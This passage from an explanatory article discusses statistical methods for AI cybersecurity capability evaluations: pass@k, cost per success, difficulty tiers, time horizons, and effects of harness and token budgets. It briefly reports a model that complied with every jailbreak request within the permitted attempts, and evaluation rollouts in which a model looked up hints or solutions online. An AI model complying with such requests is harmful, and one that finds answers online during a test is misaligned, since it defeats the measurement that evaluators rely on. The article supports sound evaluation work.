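(Both sets of scores appear to include rollouts in which the model found hints or solutions online. When OpenAI removed those rollouts, some challenges had fewer than 12 left, so it could report only pass@1 for the cleaned data.)

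On the professional tier, the gap between 98.5% and 70% means that the successes were concentrated on some of the challenges. A challenge with a success rate of 20% or more has at most a 7% chance of remaining unsolved after twelve attempts. For 30% of the challenges to remain unsolved on average, at least a quarter must have had success rates below 20%.

The two averages don't determine the full distribution of success rates across challenges. Perhaps 30% of the challenges were impossible for the model and it solved each of the others in 42% of rollouts. Or the success rates might have followed a beta distribution with parameters 0.43 and 1.02, which puts about one challenge in seven below 1% and spreads the others up to 100%. Both reproduce the published 29.6% and 70%, but with 100 attempts the model would still score 70% in the first case and would score 88% in the second.

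The number of successes on each challenge would help to tell them apart. With 16 rollouts, the beta distribution implies one or two successes on about a fifth of the challenges, while the other case implies one or two on fewer than one in a hundred.

### Predicting pass@k for more attempts than anyone has run

Evaluators would like to know what happens at pass@100 or pass@1,000 without paying for that many rollouts. The beta-binomial model offers a way to extrapolate. Once the evaluator has fitted its beta distribution, with parameters α and β, to the success counts, averaging the single-challenge formula over that distribution gives

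$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

Here *B* is the beta function, which most statistics software can calculate. For large *k*, the unsolved share shrinks roughly in proportion to *k*^−α. With the α of 0.43 from the deep research example, ten times as many attempts would cut the unsolved share by a factor of 2.7.

This is much slower than on any single challenge, where the chance of failing every attempt shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* The easier problems are soon solved, so the very hard ones make up a growing share of those left and slow the average improvement. They checked this on 128 maths problems and 159 harmful requests that attackers tried to get past models' safeguards. One model, Llama 3 8B, complied with every request within the permitted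 attempts. It had no group of extremely hard cases, and its average success rate rose faster than the other models' did.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) tested the beta-binomial method on sets of 100 to 200 problems, using 10,000 attempts per problem as the reference. In one comparison, each forecasting method received only 10,000 attempts in total. The most common older method fits a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and *k*. It treats the estimates for different *k* as independent, although they all come from the same attempts, and its forecasts often exceeded 100%. An earlier method that fits a beta distribution gave forecasts that were consistently too low for large *k*. The beta-binomial forecasts were the closest to the reference. Part of the improvement may come from how Kazdan and colleagues allocated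 their attempts, since they kept returning to the problems with the fewest successes instead of dividing the attempts equally.

None of their three datasets was a CTF benchmark, and their assumption that every problem has a success rate above zero is doubtful for CTF challenges. Under that assumption, the predicted score always approaches 100% as *k* grows. But a challenge can be impossible in a particular setup, for example because the harness lacks a necessary tool. After sixteen failures, an evaluator can't tell such a challenge from one that the model would solve once in 10,000 attempts. The two distributions that fit the deep research scores already give predictions nine points apart at *k* = 30. Success counts for each challenge would narrow that range but not eliminate it.

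### When many attempts are the right test

A large k is appropriate for modelling an attacker who can easily retry and can tell when an attempt has worked. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives several reasons why this kind of attacker can be realistic. A failed cyberattack may leave the target unchanged and the way in still open, investigators struggle to identify who was responsible, and defenders have to pick out real attacks from a stream of failed attempts and harmless traffic. A 5% success rate is only a modest obstacle for such an attacker.

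A large *k* also gives a better idea of what a model can do at all, because as *k* grows, pass@k approaches the share of challenges on which the model has any chance of success. This matters for safety decisions, where an evaluator may want to rule out an ability altogether. Changing *k* can also reverse a ranking. Suppose model A always solves half the challenges and never solves the rest, while model B solves every challenge in 20% of rollouts. A leads 50% to 20% on pass@1, but B leads 93% to 50% on pass@12.

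In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, teaches it to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They gave trained and untrained versions of a small model 100 questions that required two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. The two versions were almost tied at small k, but with 64 attempts per question, the trained version answered 81 questions and the untrained version 77.

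That difference is weak evidence of new ability. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, and if each of the six had been equally likely to favour either version, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. Sixty-four attempts are also too few to show which questions a model can't answer, because a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 64 about half the time.

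The case for a large k is weaker when the attacker has many targets. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, studied how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems. In their illustration, a solver has 120 attempts for eight problems. If it stays on each problem until it succeeds, it uses up all its remaining attempts on the third, which is very hard. They prove that, when attempts are independent, the best policy is to try each problem once, drop the solved ones and repeat with the rest.

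An attacker who follows this policy and has more targets than attempts tries each target at most once, so the expected number of successes is the number of attempts times pass@1. With deep research's scores, 96 attempts on 96 different professional challenges would capture about 28 flags. The same 96 attempts, split into twelve on each of eight challenges, would capture about six. Pass@1 is therefore the better guide to how many victims an attacker with no preference would find, while pass@12 is suited to an attacker who wants one particular target and can keep trying.

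### When consistency matters

OpenAI reports pass@1 over three rollouts for CVE-Bench, its test on real flaws in web applications, because it wants to measure consistency. Its experts consider these flaws relatively straightforward, and a model that finds them without many retries costs less to use and is less likely to trigger systems that watch for large numbers of attempts. Irregular makes a similar point about skilled attackers, often linked to states, who target one well-defended system. A single failure may alert the defenders or permanently close the way in, so these attackers need a high chance of success within very few attempts.

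Pass@1 measures consistency only indirectly, though. A score of 50% could mean that a model always solves half the challenges or that it solves all of them half the time. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, recommend looking at the spread across tasks as well as the average, and discuss a stricter score, written pass^k, which is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. For a challenge with *c* successes in *n* rollouts, the unbiased estimate is

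$$\widehat{\text{pass}^{k}}=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

This is the share of possible groups of *k* rollouts in which every rollout succeeds, and it falls as *k* grows. For example, a model with an 80% success rate has a 7% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) calculates both scores from ten runs on each of 500 software-repair tasks. The table compares two of the paper's agents with hypothetical agents that have the same average but are equally likely to solve each task.

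| Agent | All 5 attempts succeed | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Same average, equal difficulty | 0.5% | 34.4% | 88% |
| Devstral-2 | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |
| Same average, equal difficulty | 10% | 63.5% | 99% |

Both agents solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never, and this uneven difficulty lowers pass@5 and raises the chance of five successes in a row. Even so, DeepSWE-preview solved more than three times as many tasks at least once in five attempts as it solved in all five. *SWE Atlas* (2026), another test of coding agents, found that scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to solve a task in all three attempts rather than at least one. CTF scores may behave differently, but an evaluator with three rollouts of CVE-Bench could report the stricter score without further runs.

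### What a success costs

A success rate doesn't show how much the runs cost. Irregular proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones, or equivalently the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. The table uses Irregular's two examples, with pass@12 calculated from the success rates.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | pass@12 | Expected cost per success |
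|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit a misused cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | 19% | $224 |
| Move through a network and exploit a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | 40% | $965 |

The network challenge looks about twice as easy as the other challenge by pass@12, but more than four times as hard by cost. This is partly because Irregular allowed 1,000 steps per run on the network challenge and 100 on the other. Successful runs on the network challenge cost only $7.15 on average, because they stop when they reach the goal, while failed runs can continue to the limit. An attacker who gave up sooner on unpromising runs might therefore pay less than $965.

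Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved once its cost is manageable for the attackers they worry about. But the expected cost is an average. An attacker who budgets that amount for the cryptographic challenge, $224, has about a 63% chance of success and would need about $510 for a 90% chance.

The estimates can also be very uncertain when successes are rare. A rate of 4.16% could come from one success in 24 runs, or from the same ratio over more runs. If it was one in 24, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is about 0.7% to 20%, and the cost could be from $200 to $5,400.

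Prices change too, so Irregular suggests reporting token counts alongside dollars. If no attempt succeeds, the cost per success is undefined, and evaluators should report how much they spent before stopping, because failure after $10,000 of attempts is much stronger evidence of a model's limits than failure after $2.

### A PASS on any of 16 trials

OpenAI's Cyber Range marks a scenario as a PASS if the model succeeds in any of 16 trials, so a model that succeeds once gets the same result as one that succeeds every time. A model with a true success rate of 5% on a scenario would pass it 56% of the time with 16 trials and 81% of the time with 32. Any-of-*n* scores are therefore comparable only when *n* is the same.

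The rule also makes individual results unstable. If two models both have a 5% success rate on a scenario, one will pass and the other fail in about half of all comparisons. In the Firewall Evasion scenario, a model has to obtain privileged credentials through a known flaw and use them to change the network's rules. GPT-5.3-Codex passed and the later GPT-5.4 failed. Their results matched on the other 14 scenarios, so this one result accounts for the gap between their overall scores of 80% and 73%.

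One changed PASS is weak evidence for OpenAI's description of GPT-5.4's result as "a step down". A model that succeeds in 10% of trials fails all 16 almost one time in five, and a model that succeeds in 1% of trials passes about one time in seven. GPT-5.4 could even be the better of the two models at this scenario. Reporting the number of successes behind each PASS would make the comparison much more informative, because a drop from 12 out of 16 to none would be hard to attribute to chance, while chance could easily explain a drop from one to none.

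### Attempts of different length

Pass@k doesn't account for how long each attempt may last. Zhai and colleagues therefore propose PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds when each may use up to *T* rounds of interaction with its environment. They estimate it with the usual formula, using a separate set of 64 attempts for each value of *T*.

More attempts can't always make up for too few rounds. One of their examples asks for the nationality of a film's director. A model that doesn't already know has to search for the director and then for the director's nationality, so it can't look up the answer with one search per attempt, however many attempts it gets. Likewise, if a CTF challenge takes at least 20 commands to solve, a 15-step limit makes pass@k zero for every *k*. With a 30-step limit, the same model might succeed in 10% of rollouts, which would give it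 a pass@12 of 72%.

Zhai and colleagues state that the true score cannot fall when the limit *T* increases, because an attempt that succeeds within a shorter limit would also succeed within a longer one. This holds if the model behaves the same way under both limits. A model that is told how many steps remain might explore more slowly under a longer limit.

Two pass@12 scores can represent very different amounts of work if the tests set different limits on rollout length. Twelve rollouts allow 180 steps under the 15-step limit in the original Cybench tests, but 12,000 turns under the 1,000-turn limit Irregular set for GPT-5.4. Equalising the total wouldn't make the tests equivalent either, since one rollout of 180 steps gives the model time for a long solution but no fresh start after an early mistake.

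To decide whether extra attempts or extra rounds are more useful, Zhai and colleagues compare the gain from doubling *k* with the gain from adding one round to *T*. However, doubling *k* can add far more rounds in total. Starting from 12 attempts of 15 rounds, it adds up to 180 rounds, while one more round per attempt adds at most 12. If every round uses the same amount of compute, doubling the attempts has to raise the score 15 times as much to give the same gain per unit of compute.

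## How are difficulty tiers chosen, and what happens when models outgrow them?

A CTF score depends on how hard the challenges are, so evaluators sort them into difficulty tiers and often report a separate score for each tier. They may base the tiers on expert opinion, human competition results, the time a professional needs to solve each challenge, or the models' own results. These methods can rank the same challenges differently.

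### Expert judgement

OpenAI sorts its challenges into high-school, collegiate and professional tiers. According to the system card for o3 and o4-mini, its in-house cybersecurity expert decides what level of knowledge and skill each challenge requires. Challenges in the upper two tiers must also involve "non-trivial" exploitation, which means that the solution chains at least two steps, as in the Cybench login challenge, and can't be copied from a textbook.

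This rule sets the same minimum for both upper tiers, so the expert alone decides whether a challenge is collegiate or professional. OpenAI's cards don't report how often a second expert would agree.

The requirement for the lowest tier seems to have changed. In the *OpenAI o1 System Card*, OpenAI (2024) waived the exploitation requirement for the high-school challenges, which it did not use to assess risk. Four months later, the o3 card stated that most of the high-school challenges met the requirement. OpenAI may have replaced some of them or only checked the old ones against the requirement. If it replaced any, o1's 46% and o3's 89% on the high-school tier come from different tests.

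Other evaluators use similar labels. Irregular has medium and hard challenges, among other levels, but the GPT-5.4 card, which reports the results, doesn't define the levels. AISI has graded whole competitions. According to Zhang and colleagues, it rated PicoCTF as high-school level and CSAW as university level. Such a label mainly describes the intended competitors. All 40 Cybench challenges come from competitions for professionals, yet human teams solved the easiest within two minutes and needed almost 25 hours for the hardest.

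### The time the first human team took

Those figures are first-solve times, measured from a challenge's release in a competition until the first team submits the correct flag. Zhang and colleagues prefer them to the points that organisers assign, because organisers set the points before anyone has competed. Teams also have a reason to hurry, since the first to solve a challenge may win extra points or a prize.

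Some of the first-solve times may be inexact. For two of the four competitions, Zhang and colleagues used automatic announcements of each first solve. HackTheBox, which supplied 17 of the 40 challenges, had no such record, so for each challenge they used the earliest time among the eight teams that had solved the full set. If another team solved a challenge sooner but didn't finish the set, the recorded time is too long.

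Zhang and colleagues had to guess the time for the login challenge. The organisers announced four hours and 52 minutes into the event that four teams had solved it. A second batch of challenges had come out at the four-hour mark. Because the organisers had classed the login challenge as easy, Zhang and colleagues assumed it belonged to that batch and recorded 52 minutes. If it had been available from the start, the same announcement would imply a time of four hours and 52 minutes, more than five times as long.

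First solve times also depend on an event's rules and the number of teams. For HackTheBox and GlacierCTF, the clock starts when the competition starts, whether or not anyone has opened the challenge. A large team can work on every challenge at once, but a small team has to leave some for later, so an easy challenge that everyone postpones looks hard. The fastest of many teams will also usually be quicker than the fastest of a few. The HackTheBox event had 4,493 teams and GlacierCTF had 831, so a first solve time of ten minutes may not represent the same difficulty in both.

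First-solve time says little about a typical team. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, give the solve times for a cryptography challenge at ASIS CTF, a leading competition. The fastest team took 25 minutes, but the median among teams that solved it was 5 hours and 52 minutes, and only 32 of 368 teams solved it at all. (Some of the median may be time that teams spent on other challenges, because this clock also started at publication.)

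Even so, early models solved only challenges with short first-solve times. When Zhang and colleagues gave eight models one attempt at each challenge without guiding questions, no model solved a challenge that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes. Together, the models solved eight of the 11 challenges at or below that limit. Zhang and colleagues overstate this result when they say that most attempts at these easier challenges succeeded, since their own results table shows 31 successes in 88 attempts.

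Within the easier group, first-solve times barely predict which challenges the models solved. All eight models solved a cryptography challenge with a first-solve time of nine minutes, but none solved a forensics challenge with a time of four. Across the 11 challenges, the rank correlation between first-solve time and the number of models that succeeded is −0.10, where −1 would mean that slower challenges always had fewer successes and 0 would mean no relationship.

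The 11-minute limit also depended on the setup. In a joint test, the US and UK government institutes gave a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100 steps and a different harness, and the model solved a challenge with a first-solve time of 75 minutes.

### Human task times and time horizons

AISI estimates how long one expert would take to complete each task, which avoids the distortions of a race. The tasks in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) are self-contained exercises in skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest.

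Task times also provide a unit for measuring progress. AISI reports elsewhere that models are improving at cyber tasks "across all difficulty levels", but levels can't show how large the improvement is. Time horizons can show this because they measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability.

To estimate it, an evaluator runs the model on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results. A common choice is

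$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit picks the values of *h* and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Setting *P* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

$$h_{80}=h\cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$$

Suppose *h* is 64 minutes and β is 1. The model then succeeds on 94% of four-minute tasks, 80% of 16-minute tasks and 20% of tasks that take a little over four hours, so its 80% horizon is 16 minutes. If β were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be 64 minutes, but the 80% horizon would fall to four minutes. Horizons can therefore be compared only at the same success rate.

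AISI uses an 80% success rate. It estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes on tasks similar to AISI's, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI also fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the leading models over time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which is 2.8-fold growth per year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth per year.

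The second estimate doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving any one out gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from the software-engineering results of METR, a research non-profit. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either cyber trend predicted. In May 2026 AISI could not yet tell whether these results marked the start of a faster trend.

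AISI was running out of long tasks. It had only six that take a human eight hours or more, with few human timings for them, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and all six once AISI removed the token limit. If a model hardly ever fails on the longest tasks, we can't tell from the data where its success rate begins to fall, so the upper end of its time horizon is very uncertain.

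AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens partly because, without it, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The fixed limit also keeps results comparable over time, but it understates what models can do. In other tests, AISI has allowed up to 100 million tokens. Recent models gain the most from larger budgets, so the horizon may have grown faster with larger budgets than the published trend shows.

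### Grading by the models' own results

Human times show what people find hard, which may not be what models find hard. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates difficulty from the results of the test-takers, in this case the models. In a common version, the probability that model *i* solves challenge *j* is

$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

The model's ability, θ, and the challenge's difficulty, *b*, are on the same scale. When they are equal, the model succeeds half the time. The parameter *a* describes how sharply a challenge separates weaker models from stronger ones. The time-horizon curve has the same shape, but the logarithm of the model's horizon replaces ability, and the logarithm of the time humans take replaces difficulty.

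Statistical software normally estimates all the parameters together, but a small example with every *a* equal to 1 needs only a few divisions.

| | Challenge 1 | Challenge 2 | Challenge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 20% | not run (predicted: 6%) |
| Model B | 80% | not run (predicted: 50%) | 20% |

Model A's odds of success are 1 to 1 on challenge 1 and 1 to 4 on challenge 2, so challenge 2 is harder by ln 4, or about 1.4 units. Model B's odds on challenge 1 are 4 to 1, four times model A's, so B's ability is 1.4 units higher. B's odds on challenge 2 should also be four times A's, or 1 to 1, which is a 50% chance of success. On challenge 3, where B's odds are 1 to 4, A's should be 1 to 16, which is about a 6% chance. The method can compare models that attempted different sets of challenges if the sets overlap.

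Model results can't grade a challenge that every model solves or every model fails. In Zhang and colleagues' single-attempt test of eight early models, all eight solved the same one of the 40 challenges, and none solved 32 of the others. Without further assumptions, those 33 challenges have no finite difficulty estimate, which leaves only seven that can be graded. First-solve times, which range from four minutes to almost 25 hours for the 32 challenges that no model solved, can still separate them.

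The method also assumes that a single scale of ability is enough. In the same test, Llama 3 70B solved the fewest challenges, two, but one was a reverse-engineering challenge that GPT-4o failed. Each model had only one attempt per challenge, so this could be luck. But if models have different strengths, a challenge can be easy for one and hard for another, and no single difficulty value will fit both. The difficulty estimates also apply only to the setup that produced them.

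### Do the labels match what models find hard?

If OpenAI's tiers reflect difficulty for models, scores should fall from high school to collegiate to professional. They do for o1-preview, deep research, o3 and o4-mini. But OpenAI reports that o1, given 12 attempts at each challenge, solved 46.0% of the high-school set and 13.0% of both the collegiate and professional sets.

One tie between the collegiate and professional tiers is weak evidence against the difficulty labels. If each tier had 40 challenges, the 95% interval for the difference between them would be about ±15 points, so the collegiate tier could be much easier in general and the scores could still tie. On the same tests, o1-preview scored 25% on the collegiate set and 16% on the professional set. OpenAI attributes o1's lower scores mainly to weaker instruction-following, which can make a model fail easy challenges as well as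 hard ones.

The 33-point drop from o1's high-school score to its collegiate score does little to confirm the expert's grading either, because the exploitation rule applied to only one of the two sets. The choice of *k* also affects how far apart the tiers appear. Deep research's high-school and collegiate scores were almost the same at pass@12 but six points apart at pass@1.

A tier label is a poor predictor of an individual challenge's difficulty, even when the tiers' average scores are in the expected order. For example, o3 scored 68% on the collegiate tier and 59% on the professional tier. Assuming each challenge was either solved or unsolved, if someone picked one at random from each tier, o3 would have solved only the collegiate one 28% of the time and only the professional one 19% of the time.

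GPT-5.4 solved a smaller share of the challenges Irregular labeled medium than of those it labeled hard. OpenAI reports that the model solved 14 of 17 medium challenges and all five hard ones. This could easily be chance, because if the three failures had fallen at random among the 22 challenges, all three would have been medium ones 44% of the time.

### When a tier saturates

A tier is saturated when scores are so close to 100% that they no longer distinguish between models. Tiers saturate early under pass@12 because retries hide most failures. One remedy is to report pass@1 from the same rollouts. On the high-school tier, deep research scored 92% on pass@12 but only 63% on pass@1.

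In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI explains that it used to report all three difficulty tiers but now reports only professional challenges, because models have become more capable and it has invested in more rigorous benchmarks.

A change like this can make progress look like decline. The o3 scores of 89%, 68% and 59% would average 72% if the tiers were the same size. Suppose a later model scores 66% on the professional tier and its developer reports only that tier. The new score is six points below o3's average, but seven points above o3's 59% on the professional tier.

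The professional series can continue if the challenges and setup stay the same, but the other two series end. Readers can no longer see whether a new model has become worse at simple challenges, and they have to compare it with older models on a tier where those models solved very little. On a tier of 40 challenges, a model that scores 5% and one that scores 13% differ by only about three challenges, whereas an easier tier might separate them clearly.

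Harder tests delay saturation. GPT-5.6 Sol has already scored 96.7% on OpenAI's harder set of 63 challenges, and newer models have saturated Cybench. AISI is building new simulated networks and adding active defences to its tests, which also makes them more realistic.

### Partial credit on hard challenges

If a test is too hard, every model scores close to zero and the results can't separate them. Evaluators can then give credit for progress towards the flag. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called DeepRed that does this. Its ten challenges are complete virtual machines of low to moderate difficulty. The researchers used a public write-up of each challenge to list the steps of the solution as checkpoints, such as identifying a service, recovering a password or gaining a first foothold. A model's score on a challenge is the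 share of checkpoints it reaches.

The best of ten models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, reached 35% of the checkpoints on average (range 29% to 44%), and the next best reached 22%. In preliminary tests, no model captured the final flag on any of the ten challenges, so an ordinary CTF score could have been zero for every model. The results don't show what the strongest models of 2026 can do. The researchers excluded models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens, ran each challenge three times and stopped each run after 60 steps.

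Checking a flag needs only a string comparison, but deciding whether a run reached a checkpoint takes judgement. Human raters did this at first, often spending hours on a single run. On 60 runs, pairs of raters had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. To save time, Al-Kaswan and colleagues had one language model summarise each run and another decide which checkpoints the run had reached. The best combination agreed with the human raters almost as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.72. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement was worse than chance whichever model did the judging. Changing the summariser could therefore change the scores even if the tested models performed the same.

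Reaching 35% of the checkpoints is also very different from capturing 35% of the flags, because early checkpoints are often routine but each counts as much as the step that breaks the system. OpenAI's milestones for its first Cyber Range scenarios had a similar problem. In one scenario, o4-mini passed every recorded milestone without help but failed to carry out the final exploit. OpenAI left out some necessary steps because it couldn't reliably detect them, and it calls the analysis only a rough measure of progress.

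Partial credit can also reward a model for submitting more answers rather than for hacking skill. On the intermediate questions that Zhang and colleagues wrote for Cybench, o1-preview scored 47% and GPT-4o scored 29%. GPT-4o scored lower mainly because it submitted an answer to only 49% of the questions, compared with 78% for o1-preview. When they did submit an answer, o1-preview was right 60% of the time and GPT-4o 58%. When the models worked without the questions, GPT-4o captured five flags and o1-preview captured four.

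### Live competitions

Developers and researchers can also enter a model in a competition against people. The challenges are new, so their solutions can't be in the model's training data, and the ranking compares the model directly with human teams. The event is too short for anyone to improve the model. Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions in 2025, five CTFs and two network defence contests.

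Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges at PicoCTF, the event for high-school students, and placed 297th of 10,460 teams. It solved nothing at PlaidCTF or the qualifier for DEF CON CTF, two of the hardest competitions. At an invitation-only event run by Airbnb, it was in fourth place after solving 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour, but it solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th. Some challenges were hard for both models and people. In a HackTheBox contest, Claude failed only one of 20 challenges, and that challenge also had the lowest success rate among human teams, about 14%.

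A ranking depends on which teams are counted. At PicoCTF, Claude placed in the top 3% of all registered teams, but in the top 5% of the 6,533 teams that solved at least one challenge. Claude's score of zero at PlaidCTF was typical, since about 70% of teams solved nothing.

The way people run the model also matters. At the HackTheBox contest, a researcher started Claude 32 minutes late. It finished 30th of 161 teams, and Anthropic calculates that it would have finished 22nd if it had started on time. At PicoCTF, Claude made its slowest progress while a researcher was pasting challenges into the chat website, and did far better with direct access to Kali Linux. GPT-5 placed 25th of the 368 teams that solved at least one challenge in ASIS CTF's qualifying round, but it had some human help. Reworr and colleagues had people give it some of the challenges through ChatGPT and show it the error message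 when a solution failed.

Ranks are a poor basis for measuring progress over time. GPT-5's result at ASIS is hard to compare with Claude's zeros a few months earlier because the events had different challenges and opponents. A competition also can't be rerun with a later model. The old challenges may still work, but their solutions are often online by then, and the human teams are no longer competing. Some human competitors also use AI. Reworr and colleagues observed that at least a quarter of the participants did so at another event in 2025. If that share grows, a model will have to improve just to keep the same rank.

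## Which parts of the harness and setup move the score?

To measure how one part of the setup affects a score, an evaluator has to change only that part and keep everything else the same, including the model and the challenges. Few published tests do this cleanly. Many change several parts at once or use a different model with each setup.

### Rounds and attempts

A round limit caps how many times the model may respond and see the result of its command. Wei and colleagues varied this limit while keeping the harness and model the same. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a small open model, on the 40 Cybench challenges, 200 from university competitions (NYU CTF) and 36 from InterCode-CTF, which draws on the high-school competition PicoCTF. The table shows how many challenges the model solved in an average run, calculated from the failures they report.

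| Benchmark | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (36) | 17.3 (48%) | 19.8 (55%) | 20.9 (58%) |
| NYU CTF (200) | 5.1 (2.6%) | 6.5 (3.3%) | 6.8 (3.4%) |
| Cybench (40) | 2.0 (5.0%) | 2.6 (6.5%) | 2.5 (6.3%) |

Tripling the round limit helped on the high-school challenges but added fewer than two solutions on either of the harder sets. Even the gain from 20 to 30 rounds on InterCode-CTF may be noise, because another estimate in the same paper puts the 20-round result at 20.9 as well.

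The extra rounds did change why the model failed. On NYU CTF, the number of challenges that failed because the model ran out of rounds fell from 131 to 73. Failures in which the harness couldn't parse the model's output rose from 14 to 61, and failures in which the text outgrew the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once, rose from 13 to 32. Most of the rollouts that no longer hit the round limit failed in some other way. Some rollouts made no progress because the model repeated the same response until the limit. In one 60-round example, it began repeating itself in round 5.

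Extra attempts raised the score more than longer attempts did. On InterCode-CTF with 20 rounds, the share of challenges solved at least once rose from 58% with one attempt to 72% with three and 81% with ten. Wei and colleagues emphasise a gain of more than 40% for under $36 of computing, but they compare pass@k with a baseline pass@1 of 58%. Ten ordinary attempts already produce a relative gain of 39%, so repeated attempts account for most of that result.

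The budget of eight hours on one high-end graphics processor would allow either 33 rollouts per challenge at 20 rounds each or five at 50 rounds each. The shorter rollouts are probably better for this model, since its single-attempt score stopped improving at 40 rounds.

### Token budgets

The strongest models make much better use of long rollouts. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt in tests it published with Irregular in March 2026. About 8% of its tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so doubling it from 25 to 50 million tokens added about as much as doubling it from 2.5 to 5 million. Older models gained less than newer ones.

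AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares models' 80% time horizons at two token budgets. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, the same budget increase raised the estimate from about two hours to 14.

An evaluator can compare token budgets using a single set of rollouts. They run every attempt with the larger budget, record how many tokens each success took, and count any success that took more than 2.5 million tokens as a failure at the smaller budget. This removes the noise of a fresh set of rollouts, but it assumes that the limit itself doesn't change how the model behaves.

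The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it exceeds the length of the suite's longest task, which is 12 hours. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

A small token budget affects long tasks most. For 78 of its cyber tasks, AISI compared the time a human needs with the fewest tokens any model used to solve the task. Together with a set of software tasks, the results fit a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a human ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend. No model completed one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, on a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

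Because newer models gain more from a large token budget, the budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the past year, AISI finds the trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so the horizon doubles in about five-eighths of the time at the larger budget.

A larger budget doesn't help on every benchmark. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, as it can by running an exploit and looking for the flag.

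### Managing a full context window

A large token budget helps little if the rollout ends when the context window is full. Compaction lets the rollout continue by replacing earlier turns with a summary, usually one the model writes itself.

A simplified example shows how token budgets and compaction interact. Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the memory, the harness sends the whole memory to the model at every turn, and the evaluator counts every token the model reads. Each turn then uses more tokens than the one before. A budget of 2.5 million tokens lasts about 70 turns, and the memory then holds only 70,000 tokens. With a 200,000-token window and no compaction, the rollout fills the window after about 200 turns and ends. It has used 20 million tokens by then, so raising the budget from 20 to 50 million would change nothing. If the harness compacts the memory to a short summary whenever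 it reaches 130,000 tokens, a budget of 50 million lasts about 750 turns.

In this example, compaction makes no difference at the small budget and a very large difference at the big one. So when a score rises with a larger budget, the rise may depend entirely on the harness's use of compaction. AISI used compaction in its 50-million-token tests and says it can't precisely separate the harness's contribution from the model's. But it used the same type of harness for older and newer models, so the newer models' larger gains probably come at least partly from the models themselves.

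*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) has the same difficulty. Every condition combined a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, compaction at 130,000 tokens, and up to 999 answer submissions per rollout, so a comparison with an ordinary setup would show only their joint effect. The number of submissions matters because some harnesses end the rollout at the first wrong answer. More submissions let a model correct a misplaced bracket or a wrong capital letter, though it still can't realistically guess a long random flag.

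OpenAI's comparison of two models suggests that compaction helps. On the web-application flaws in CVE-Bench, GPT-5.2 scored 11 percentage points lower than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier model for programming. OpenAI notes that Codex-Max can continue its work across several context windows. If long rollouts filled the context window, GPT-5.2 might have had to stop while Codex-Max continued.

But the two models also had different training, and Codex-Max may be better at this kind of task. With 34 challenges, 11 points is fewer than four challenges, so chance may also explain some of the gap. GPT-5.2 outscored Codex-Max on a test of real programming tasks from inside OpenAI, so Codex-Max's advantage doesn't extend to all long technical work. To isolate the effect of compaction, OpenAI would have to run Codex-Max without it or run GPT-5.2 in a harness that provides it.

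### Prompts and workflow

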